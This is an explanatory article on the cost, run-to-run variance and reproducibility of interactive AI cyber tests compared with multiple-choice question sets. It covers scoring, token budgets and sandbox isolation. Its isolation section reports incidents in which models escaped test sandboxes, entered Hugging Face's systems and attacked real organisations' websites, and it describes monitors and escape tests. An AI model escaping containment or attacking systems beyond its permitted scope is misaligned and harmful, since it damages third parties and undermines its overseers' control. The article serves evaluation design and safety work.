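# Cost, variance and reproducibility of interactive cyber tests compared with multiple-choice question sets

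## How the two kinds of test produce a score

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write code, explain software flaws and operate a computer through typed commands. These skills help both defenders and attackers of computer systems, so AI companies, government institutes and university groups try to measure them with two kinds of test. A static question set is a fixed list of questions with an answer key, and it can be scored without a running computer environment. In an interactive task, the model issues commands to a live system, sees the results and is scored on what it achieved.

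Question sets and interactive tests both produce a percentage, and papers report the two side by side. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), for instance, puts three question sets and several collections of hands-on tasks in one results table. But the two kinds of test arrive at their percentages very differently, which strongly affects what a score costs and whether anyone can reproduce it.

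### One question, from prompt to key

*CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of security questions that GPT-3.5 wrote from standards and textbooks and that human experts then reviewed. One kind of question that many models get wrong, according to the paper, asks for the short notation for the subnet mask 255.255.248.0. Written in binary, the mask starts with 21 ones, so the answer is /21. If the options were A) /20, B) /21, C) /22 and D) /23, the correct choice would be B.

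The harness, the software that presents the items and records the scores, inserts the question and the options into a prompt template. The template usually includes an instruction on how to reply, such as "answer with one letter". The model then generates text, normally choosing each word with some randomness, so the same question can get different replies.

A small piece of code called the parser then looks for a letter in the model's reply. This is trivial if the reply is "B". But if the reply is "A mask of 255.255.248.0 has 21 leading ones, so B", a parser that takes the first standalone capital letter will record A. The harness compares the recorded letter with the key and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The final score is accuracy, the share of ones. *RedSage* (2026), a paper on a security-trained model, describes CyberMetric's scoring the same way.

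The parser, the code that reads a model's answers from its replies, can ruin a score by itself. Tihanyi and colleagues report that Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, got 5% on 500 questions and 4.8% on 10,000. Guessing at random among four options gives about 25%, so a model that was choosing letters would have to know many of the answers and avoid them to score 5%. Tihanyi and colleagues don't explain the result. The most likely explanation is that the parser could not read the model's replies, in which case the 5% measures how the model formatted them.

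Answers to some question sets are harder to parse. In *AICrypto* (2025), a test of cryptography skills, 17 of the 135 multiple-choice questions have more than one correct answer, so the parser has to extract a set of letters. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that was not trained to follow instructions. Its evaluation used only two of the five parts of CTIBench, a threat intelligence test, because most of the parts require a model to follow instructions consistently. A score on a question set therefore depends on both what the model knows and whether it replies in the expected form.

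### One capture-the-flag task, from start-up to checker

The most common interactive tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), in which human teams search deliberately vulnerable systems for a secret string called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four such competitions. In one task, the model must get past a login page that uses one-time passwords.

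The harness first starts the sandbox, the isolated containers or virtual machines where the task runs. In this task, one container runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux with security tools, and another runs the login site. The model receives the site's address and a copy of its files. The copy contains only a dummy flag, so the model has to get the real one from the running site.

In each round, the model writes some reasoning and one action, which is either a command, such as one to print a file, or an answer. If it is a command, the harness runs it in the Kali container, returns the output, and adds the exchange to the model's memory, which in this set-up holds the original prompt and the last three exchanges. An attempt ends when the model submits an answer or has used 15 rounds.

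An attempt's budget is a limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), turns, time or money. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) allows 150 steps for attacks on web applications and 500 for attacks that spread through a network of machines, with a two-hour time limit as well. A model may also stop early if it judges the job finished.

Last, a checker scores the run. In Cybench, it gives 1 if the submitted string matches the flag and 0 if not. It also gives 1 if the flag appears in a command's output, even if the model never submits it. A model that finds the flaw but runs out of rounds one command before getting the flag scores 0, the same as a model that did nothing. Cybench has a separate mode that uses intermediate questions to give partial credit.

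Many tasks have no flag, so the checker inspects the state of the system instead. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an AI agent that may write that it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to security. For some web flaws, their checker tests whether the model's proof can read a random string stored in the application's database. For networks, it looks for marker files on each machine.

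Any part of this setup can break, so careful builders write a reference solution, a known working solution, to show that a task can be solved and that the checker scores it correctly. Zhang and colleagues wrote one for every task and rerun them automatically, because many CTF challenges in circulation no longer build or cannot be solved. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic suggests suspecting the task first if a strong model fails it in all of a hundred attempts.

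### What has to stay the same

Reproducing a score on a question set requires keeping the questions, answer key, model version, prompt, sampling settings and parser fixed. Most of these fit in a few files.

Like a multiple-choice score, an interactive score depends on the model version and the prompt. It also depends on the harness, tools, sandbox, hardware, network, limits and checker. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a pseudoterminal, a command line that keeps its state between commands, its best-of-three score fell from 17.5% to 10%. With the same change, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20%. They also had to raise the limit on reply length for OpenAI's o1-preview from 2,000 tokens to 32,768, because the model often returned nothing under the lower limit.

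Network access can also vary. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a version of the same 40 tasks for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, can run in a sandbox with unrestricted network access or in one that filters which sites the model can reach. The organisers of the original competitions have published detailed write-ups of their challenges. A model with unrestricted access could in principle look one up, so the two settings may not measure the same thing. When a test has a time limit, such as two hours, a model can run fewer commands on a slower machine.

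An infrastructure failure occurs when the sandbox, network, harness or model provider, rather than the model's own choices, ends or alters an attempt. With a question set, there are few ways for this to happen other than a dropped connection to the model. In an interactive task, any container can cause one.

### Attempts, sweeps and success rates

An attempt is one complete try at one task or question (Anthropic calls it a trial). A sweep is one attempt at every item in a test. Some papers use "run" to mean a sweep, and others use it to mean a single attempt.

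The success probability is the chance that a given model, in a given set-up, succeeds in one attempt at a given task. Nobody observes it directly. One attempt gives a 1 or a 0, and only repetition shows whether the 1 came from a task the model always solves or from a lucky day. Three standard measures build on it. For a task with success probability p:

- pass@1 is p itself, the chance of success in one attempt.
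- pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if the attempts are independent.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k under the same assumption.

With p = 0.5 and three attempts, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so pass@3 is 0.875. The chance that all three succeed, pass^3, is also 0.125. The same model on the same task therefore scores 87.5% or 12.5% depending on the measure. An attacker who can retry without penalty cares about pass@k, while a company that wants a dependable security assistant cares about pass^k.

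For a whole test, the tester computes each measure for each task and then averages across tasks. The order matters because the same average solve rate can produce different pass@3 scores. If a model solves each of two tasks half the time, pass@1 is 0.5 and pass@3 is 0.875. If it always solves one task and never solves the other, pass@1 is still 0.5, but pass@3 is also only 0.5 because retrying the second task doesn't help.

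In the web tests of Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found 16.1% of the vulnerabilities per attempt on average and 28.2% in at least one of three attempts. The second figure would also have been 16.1% if the model had either always or never found each vulnerability, and about 41% if every vulnerability had carried the same 16.1% chance in three independent attempts. The actual result lies between these, so the model had a decent chance of finding some of the vulnerabilities and almost no chance of finding many others. Liu and colleagues print the 16.1% under the heading "Pass@3 (Avg.)", but it would usually be called an estimate of pass@1 from three attempts.

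Scores have two kinds of uncertainty. Run-to-run variance is the spread of scores when the same model repeats the same items in the same set-up. Item-sampling error arises because the test includes only a sample of the possible items, and repeating those items does not remove it. The expected cost per success is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. For example, if one of four $5 attempts succeeds, the cost per success is $20.

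### Repeatable, reproducible, valid

A test is repeatable if the same team gets the same result when it runs the test again, and reproducible if another team can get that result from the published materials. If a laboratory keeps its tasks, harness and sandbox private, other teams can't reproduce its results, even if the laboratory can repeat them reliably.

Whether the score measures what its users think it measures, its validity, is a separate matter. While checking CyberMetric's questions, Tihanyi and colleagues found one about which web server dominates the market. The key gave Apache, which was correct in 2015, but by 2024 the answer was Nginx. With an outdated key like this, a well-informed model loses the point every time, whichever team runs the test. They estimate that 2–3% of the 10,000 questions still have some problem.

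Even if every answer in the key were correct, a multiple-choice score would not show whether a model can apply what it knows about security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a question set on hazardous knowledge, treats a low score as more informative than a high one. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows in the right order.

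The results reported by Sanz-Gómez and colleagues fit this. GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3-32B scored nearly the same on CyberMetric questions, at 87% and 88%. On a selection of fewer than 40 Cybench tasks, GPT-5 solved 28% and Qwen3-32B solved 10%. That gap is only about half a dozen tasks, and the researchers work for a company whose own models appear in the same table, though neither of these two is theirs. Still, the question scores alone gave no reason to expect the gap.

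Practice with the multiple-choice format can also raise a model's score without adding security knowledge. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) trained models for security work and kept multiple-choice prompts and lettered answers out of their synthetic training data because most of their planned tests use that format.

Interactive tasks have their own validity problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that carefully chosen capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks are effective proxies for real hacking. Liu and colleagues object that hunting for a flag leaves out much of a real intrusion, such as finding a way in and moving from machine to machine.

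### How many items the main tests hold

The largest question sets contain tens of thousands of items. *SecBench* (2024) is the largest well-known set, although about four fifths of it is in Chinese. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) introduced CSEBenchmark, which sorts its questions by the knowledge that security jobs require. The count for the cybersecurity part of WMDP comes from *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget hazardous material.

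| Test | Kind | Items | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecBench | questions | 44,823 | *SecBench* |
| CSEBenchmark | questions | 11,050 | *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* |
| CyberMetric | questions | 80, 500, 2,000 or 10,000 | Tihanyi and colleagues |
| CTIBench, multiple-choice part | questions | 2,500 | *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* |
| SecEval | questions | over 2,000 | Sanz-Gómez and colleagues |
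| WMDP, cybersecurity part | questions | 1,987 | *ICCU* |
| AICrypto, question part | questions | 135 | *AICrypto* |
| AICrypto, CTF part | interactive | 150 | *AICrypto* |
| AgentCyberRange, web part | interactive | 110 vulnerabilities in 15 applications | Liu and colleagues |
| XBOW | interactive | 104 | Liu and colleagues |
| Cybench | interactive | 40 | Zhang and colleagues |
| AutoPenBench, as used in CAIBench | interactive | 29 | Sanz-Gómez and colleagues |
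| PentestGPT's test set | interactive | 13 | Liu and colleagues |
| AgentCyberRange, network part | interactive | 8 networks | Liu and colleagues |
| The Last Ones | interactive | one attack chain of 32 steps | Liu and colleagues |

The counts for both kinds of test make them look a little larger than they are. The technical report on the Foundation AI model uses the 500-question version of CyberMetric because the larger versions add machine-written questions without the same human validation. In the web part of AgentCyberRange, the model looks for as many flaws as it can in a whole application on each attempt, so the 110 vulnerabilities come from 15 environments and are not 110 separate tasks. AgentCyberRange also has eight networks containing 156 machines, but 113 are decoys that play no part in the attack.

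In most pairings of a question set with an interactive test, the question set has at least fifty times as many items. One question in the full CyberMetric set therefore changes the score by only 0.01 percentage points, while one task in Cybench changes it by 2.5. There are exceptions. AICrypto has more CTF tasks than questions, and CyberGym, a collection of tasks built on real software vulnerabilities, is also large.

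## What a test costs to build and run

A question set usually has far more items than an interactive test, but it is usually cheaper to run because each item takes so little work. The cost of either kind of test is

total cost = F + N × k × c

where N is the number of items, k is the number of attempts at each one, and c is the average cost of an attempt. F is the fixed cost: writing the items, building and checking any environments, and isolating them from real systems. The cost of an attempt includes the tokens that the model reads and writes, the machines that the sandbox occupies, any paid services that the model calls, and the time that staff spend reviewing the record.

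For a question set, c is almost entirely the cost of tokens. An interactive task can incur all four kinds of cost, though most published dollar figures include only token costs.

### Running a question set

Suppose a multiple-choice set has 2,000 questions, about the size of WMDP's cybersecurity part, and each prompt is 200 tokens long. At $4 per million input tokens, the 400,000 input tokens cost $1.60. If the model answers each question in 5 tokens, the 10,000 output tokens add $0.20 at $20 per million, for a total of $1.80. If it reasons for 1,000 tokens before each answer, the output grows to 2.01 million tokens and the total cost rises to $41.80.

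Those were the list prices of Claude Opus 5.5 on 10 November 2026, according to Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026), which also lists the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. The prices below for GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and those for GPT-5.5 come from *TraceBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find causes in time-series data.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 2,000 short answers | 2,000 answers with reasoning |
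|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.05 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.90 | $20.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $1.80 | $41.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | $2.30 | $62.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | not available | $83.60 |

The last two columns are approximate, since models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Fable 5.2 has no price for short answers because, as TecAdmin notes, users can't turn off its reasoning. Reasoning makes the test more than twenty times as expensive at any of these prices, so a cost quoted for a question set means little without the length of the replies.

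Anthropic halves Fable 5.2's prices for requests sent as a batch. Batching suits a question set, because no question depends on the answer to another, but not an interactive task, where the model has to see the output of one command before choosing the next.

### Running an interactive test

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran a 39-task version of Cybench three times with each of several models, for a total of 117 attempts per model. The models could use a command line and Python, and could submit up to three flags per attempt. In most runs, the harness stopped an attempt once it had cost $2.10 and counted it as a failure. The models were not told about this cap.

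| Model | Cap per attempt | Success rate | Refused attempts | Cost of all attempts | Reported cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 | $42.47 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 | $48.88 | $1.45 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, same run cut off earlier | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 | $30.43 | $1.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | 10 | $40.66 | $1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 | $94.58 | $3.18 |
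| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | 39 | $36.63 | $1.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 | $1.55 | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 | $1.64 | none |

Three sweeps of Cybench with GPT-5.5 cost $42.47, while one sweep of the 2,000 questions with reasoning would cost $62.30 at the same model's prices. Cybench is cheaper here only because it has so few items. Each Cybench attempt costs about 36 cents, compared with 3 cents for a question answered with reasoning and a tenth of a cent for one with a short answer.

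Caching is one reason an attempt can cost as little as 36 cents. In many harnesses, the model rereads the whole record of the attempt before each new command, so the input grows every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and an attempt lasts 20 turns, close to GPT-5.5's average of 20.6 tool calls, the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens. At $5 per million, they cost $1.05. But OpenAI charges only $0.50 per million for GPT-5.5 input that it has recently processed and stored. With perfect caching, only the 20,000 new tokens cost the full price, and the input for the whole attempt costs about $0.20.

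Whether this discount applies can depend on how the harness connects to the model. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested how far models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. About 99% of requests could reuse stored text when the harness connected directly to the model providers, but none could when it used an intermediary service. Connecting directly halved the cost and left the scores unchanged.

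Cost also depends on the number of turns. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per attempt, seven times as many as GPT-5.5, and its run cost slightly more. It succeeded in 86.4% of attempts under the $2.10 cap. When Kassianik and colleagues rescored the same run, counting an attempt as failed once its cost passed $0.80, the success rate fell to 76.1%. Setting the lower cap from the start would have saved $18.

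Which model costs more to run can depend on the test. The same study included a defensive test, in which models answer questions about an intrusion by searching security logs. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $28.80 on that test and GPT-5.5 cost $56.42, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 was the more expensive of the two on Cybench.

### How far the price of a run can vary

Cybench is a cheap interactive test by current standards. In the web tests of Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 used an average of 14.8 million tokens per attempt at one application, about six times as many as the whole set of 2,000 questions takes with reasoning. At GPT-5.5's input prices, those tokens would cost about $7 if all were cached and $74 if none were. Attempts at the multi-machine networks averaged 37.4 million tokens. In the V8 tests, the average cost per attempt ranged from $0.77 to $203.93, depending on the model.

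Tests of AI agents outside security vary just as widely in cost. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of $163 per run for *SWE-bench Verified*, a test of fixing real software bugs. A single task cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and harness. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass of SWE-bench Multimodal, a version with images, cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models.

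Interactive tests can cost so much that researchers leave some models out. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares models on nine agent tests, the cheapest of which averages $13 per evaluation. It omits Claude Opus 4.1 from a web-browsing test because the expected cost was about $20,000. Few multiple-choice question sets would be missing results because of cost.

Dollar figures also go out of date quickly. Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 July 2026 for $40.66. Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Luna's input, output and cached-input prices by 80% on 30 July. If the original figure used list prices, the same tokens would have cost about $8 three weeks later. In November, OpenAI priced its new top model 20% below the one it had launched in September, and cut the cached-input price by 60%, according to Hardwareluxx's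 *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. If papers give token counts split into new input, cached input and output, readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

### What the totals leave out

Kassianik and colleagues include only the model providers' charges in their Cybench totals. They price the command line and Python at zero and leave out storage, the time analysts spend reviewing results, and Kubernetes, the system that runs the containers. This is reasonable for comparing models, which all use the same sandbox, but it makes the $42.47 a poor estimate of what another team would spend to get the same result.

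Interactive tests can need a lot of storage and machine time. Each of Lee and Brumley's 41 environments takes up about 80 GB, so together they need more than three terabytes. Liu and colleagues' networks have about 20 machines each, and a GPT-5.5 attempt keeps a network running for an average of 85 minutes. After each attempt, the harness has to restore the machines to their starting state, or the next attempt may begin with files left over from the last one.

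Paid services are a smaller cost in most tests, but they can add up. In the defensive test, a web search cost half a cent, while a full history of who had registered an internet domain cost $1.29, more than the cost of three average GPT-5.5 attempts at Cybench. Kassianik and colleagues allowed at most three such purchases per question. They stored the results to avoid paying twice, but still counted the full price toward each model's cost so that models tested later would not look cheaper.

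Staff time is the hardest cost to find in any paper. The GPT-5.5 run on Cybench took four launches over about two and a half hours because the first three hit a usage quota, and someone presumably had to notice and restart it. To check 2,337 attempts, Lee and Brumley wrote a program to search every record for signs of cheating, refusals and other problems, then read a sample by hand. With a multiple-choice set, a reviewer who doubts a score can usually check it by reading one reply and one line of the answer key.

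### Refusals make a test look cheap

GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per solve in the Cybench table, at $0.42, but it refused 106 of its 117 attempts. The harness ended an attempt at the first refusal, so refusals cost almost nothing. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts for a total of $1.64, about 1.4 cents each.

The 11 attempts that Sol didn't refuse all succeeded. Together they cost at most $1.55, or 14 cents each, while an average GPT-5.5 attempt cost 36 cents at the same token prices. They were therefore probably short, easy tasks, and the $0.42 says little about what Sol would cost on the other tasks. (The reported figure is three times the cost per successful attempt, because it divides the cost of three sweeps by the number of tasks solved in an average one.)

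Kassianik and colleagues count refusals as failures, which gives Sol a score of 9.4% on Cybench. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 refused attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 from their success rates. Excluding Sol's refusals in the same way would have given it a score of 100% from the same 117 attempts. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for measuring what a customer gets from the model as sold, but it is misleading as a measure of what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

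In a second run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, Sol's score on Cybench rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 65.8% to 85.5%, but Luna fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute these changes to verification alone, because the date had also changed and OpenAI's systems may have too. Still, Sol's rise is far too large to explain by luck on 39 tasks. The refusal column is worth checking before comparing costs between models.

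### Building the environments

Multiple-choice question sets are much cheaper to build and maintain than interactive tests. They are not always cheaper to run, since three sweeps of Cybench can cost less than one sweep of a question set.

A multiple-choice question needs a writer, a reviewer and an answer key. If a key goes out of date, as CyberMetric's did on web servers, correcting it means changing one letter. An interactive task needs working software with the right flaw in it, everything the software depends on, a checker, a reference solution and a way to reset it all. Six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, helped build Liu and colleagues' tests. Part of the work was adding 36 artificial flaws that a model could reach only after using the application properly.

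Public databases list a huge number of real software flaws, each with an identifier called a CVE, but many are hard to turn into test tasks. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a project that builds environments to train security models, started with 119,732 candidate records after screening and could turn far fewer into environments that work reliably. For many of the rest, the vulnerable version of the software had disappeared, the version named in the record didn't contain the flaw, the published demonstration didn't work, or nobody could recover the old tools needed to build the program.

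Researchers now hand much of this work to AI agents. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) calls rebuilding environments by hand infeasible for hundreds of bugs, so it gives coding agents the bug report and a demonstration, and they build the rest. This can be inexpensive. On average, the system in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) spent about $2 and 18 minutes on a successful attempt, and up to $4 and 35 minutes on a failed one. If half its attempts succeeded, each usable environment would cost about $6 in model fees.

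*RangeFactory* (2026) is the best evidence that automation could remove the bottleneck. It assembles networks of vulnerable machines from a library of parts, and took 26 minutes of automated work for each network that passed its checks. Nobody had to configure or label the individual networks. But every attack path is a straight line of three steps, whereas most of Liu and colleagues' networks involve five or six machines in the attack and surround them with decoys. The RangeFactory team also didn't record how many hours people spent preparing the library and the software that connects its parts, which would be the most useful figure for estimating the fixed cost.

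Agents do much worse when they have to find and prepare everything themselves. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the CVE identifiers of 30 flaws in the built-in software of internet-connected devices such as routers. The models had to find the software, get it running without the original hardware and trigger the flaw. Each model had three tries at each flaw, and the models succeeded in only 8 of the 150 pairings of model and flaw (5.3%). In 45.3% of all runs, the model built an imitation of the vulnerable software and attacked that instead.

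This case is unusually hard because device software often won't start without its hardware, so the 5.3% shouldn't be read as a general success rate. The imitations matter more for the cost of a test, because a builder who accepted them would end up with tasks that run and have a solution but measure nothing about the real flaw. A person or a program therefore has to check every environment an agent produces. SEC-bench Pro does this automatically by testing a vulnerable and a repaired version of each environment before admitting it.

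A finished environment also needs maintenance. *NICE* (2026) describes vulnerable set-ups in a form that a computer can rebuild and test, partly because the images and instructions in training labs keep breaking. It keeps every component at a set version and regularly reruns an automatic test. Lee and Brumley took a similar approach with V8. They used a fixed operating system image and took each software package, and each library that V8 needs, as it stood on a set date. Otherwise, an update to one library could change how a flaw behaves, or remove it.

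Teams can share most of these costs. A group that downloads Cybench doesn't have to pay to build its 40 tasks, and if a hundred groups use a test, the building cost per group is small. The cost of isolation is harder to share because each group has to secure its own machines.

### Isolation after the incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), states that in six of those runs Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations.

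Those six runs took place in an environment provided by Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real website and attacked it. The failure rate was about one run in 23,500, so a developer that runs well over a hundred thousand attempts can expect several failures.

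Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Both its internal tests and those of outside partners had resumed by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the halt lasted less than six weeks. A halt is a burden on top of the money spent on testing, because a developer that can't test a model either delays the release or releases it with less evidence.

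Anthropic now asks outside testers who receive unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow the same rules it applies to its own tests. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's own interface, and the access keys for that interface must stay outside the sandbox. Testers must confirm that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. They must also let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

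Part of F recurs with every new model because testers must repeat the escape test. They can check a reference solution once and use it for years, but a new model may find a way out that the last one missed. Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable. Careful builders already did this for the sake of the score, but Anthropic's reason is that a model that can't reach its target tends to look for another one.

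Other rules add to the cost of each attempt. A monitor has to follow the model's reasoning, commands and network traffic, stop the attempt if the model goes outside the permitted scope, and alert a person. If the monitor is itself a language model, it uses additional tokens. If it stops an attempt by mistake, the tester has to deal with an infrastructure failure. Prompts must also list the systems the model may touch, which could make new scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

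Anthropic doesn't say how much following these rules costs. They don't apply to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards, such as a university group running Cybench on a public model. That group may get many more refusals, however, and testers who can avoid those refusals have to pay for the stricter isolation.

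## How the permitted budget changes the score

An attempt that runs out of budget scores 0 even if the model was close to the flag, so an interactive score applies only to the budget used in the test. A curve showing the share of attempts that succeed within each budget gives a fuller result.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, each with a limit of 50 million tokens. Four succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 45 million tokens, and the fifth fails, so the model scores 80%. With a limit of 20 million it would have scored 60%, and with a limit of 2 million only 20%.

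A tester can rescore long attempts at each lower limit instead of rerunning the task, as Kassianik and colleagues did with their $0.80 cap. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) draw their curves the same way in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Rescoring can't show how a model would do with a larger budget than its attempts were given. Kassianik and colleagues report that DeepSeek v4 Pro gained nothing on Cybench from budgets above $0.80 per attempt, but they had stopped its attempts at $0.75.

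The method also assumes that a model would have behaved the same way under the lower limit. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports a small test of this outside security. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, a model passed 1 of 48 runs on simulation-building tasks. With twice that limit, it passed 32 of 62. The researchers then told the model that it had 115,000 tokens but allowed it 230,000. It passed 4 of 4 runs on two tasks where it had passed 1 of 8 under the real lower limit. The pass rate apparently depended on the enforced limit rather than the stated one, though four runs are not many.

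### The AISI and Irregular study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular measured how much the limit affects scores on security tasks, and AISI published the results on 5 March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each ran part of its private test collection on models released in November 2025 and on older ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model could read 50 million tokens at once, so both used software that let the model keep track of a long history within a fixed amount of text.

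Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI concludes that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

If each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points, each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5 after that another 100 million.

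Single attempts were still affordable, costing AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. The number of attempts makes the bill large. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model.

AISI warns that its samples are large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to give precise success rates, and that more data could shift the curves. It also can't separate the model's contribution to the gain from the harness's. The 8% probably represents only a few tasks, or about six if the collection was about as large as the 71-task suite that AISI researchers used later.

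### Later tests with 2026 models

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, published curves for ten models on those 71 capture-the-flag tasks in June 2026. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the test for improvement was weak. A model counted as improving if its slope over the last doubling of the budget exceeded one percentage point per tenfold increase. With five attempts per task, two successes during that doubling, out of 355 attempts, are enough to meet this threshold.

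The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, shows the effect of the budget more clearly because the models levelled off at different scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off after completing few of the 32 steps, and Claude Mythos Preview levelled off close to the maximum. The three other models were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the whole chain with a budget below 30 million tokens.

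The same article estimates how the budget changes a model's time horizon, which here means how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, the horizon rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate needs some caution because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which AISI gives as 12 hours. On the longest tasks, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeed almost every time even with 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget can improve their scores only slightly.

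Among models released over the past year, the horizon also grows about 60% faster when AISI measures it at the higher budget. A horizon that doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens would double about every three months at 50 million. Testing with a low limit can therefore underestimate progress between generations as well as a single model's ability.

The reason appears to be that agents run out of tokens on long tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at each task with the time a skilled person would need, and found that a task ten times as long takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens. But human time is a poor guide to how many tokens any single task will take. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with token use on 500 software repairs and found only a modest correlation. About 7% of the repairs rated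 at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour. AISI's tasks cover a much wider range of lengths, which probably makes the overall trend easier to see.

These AISI publications share tasks and some data, so they don't independently confirm one another. Evidence from outside AISI is mixed. Kassianik and colleagues found that raising the spending cap on Cybench from $0.80 to $2.10 added 18.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 2.6 for GPT-5.5, which had already solved most tasks cheaply. On their defensive test, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap to $4.20 moved its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within chance. In software engineering, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token budget from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro.

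### Expected cost per success

To estimate how much an attacker would have to spend, a defender needs the cost per attempt as well as the success rate. If attempts cost c on average and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected cost per success, E, is c/p. This is because the attacker pays c for the first attempt and, if it fails, which has probability 1 − p, expects to pay E again. So E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives E = c/p. For example, if attempts cost $10 and succeed 5% of the time, the expected cost per success is $200.

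The $200 is an average. Twenty attempts would cost $200 and still have a 36% chance of all failing. An attacker who wanted a 95% chance of success would have to budget for 59 attempts, or $590.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for reporting the cost per success next to the success rate. In a challenge based on the misuse of a cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. In another, which required moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular would treat both challenges as practically solved. That seems right for an attacker who can retry freely, but the $965 figure is uncertain. The 4.16% rate may come from one success in 24 attempts, in which case a second success would have roughly halved the cost per success.

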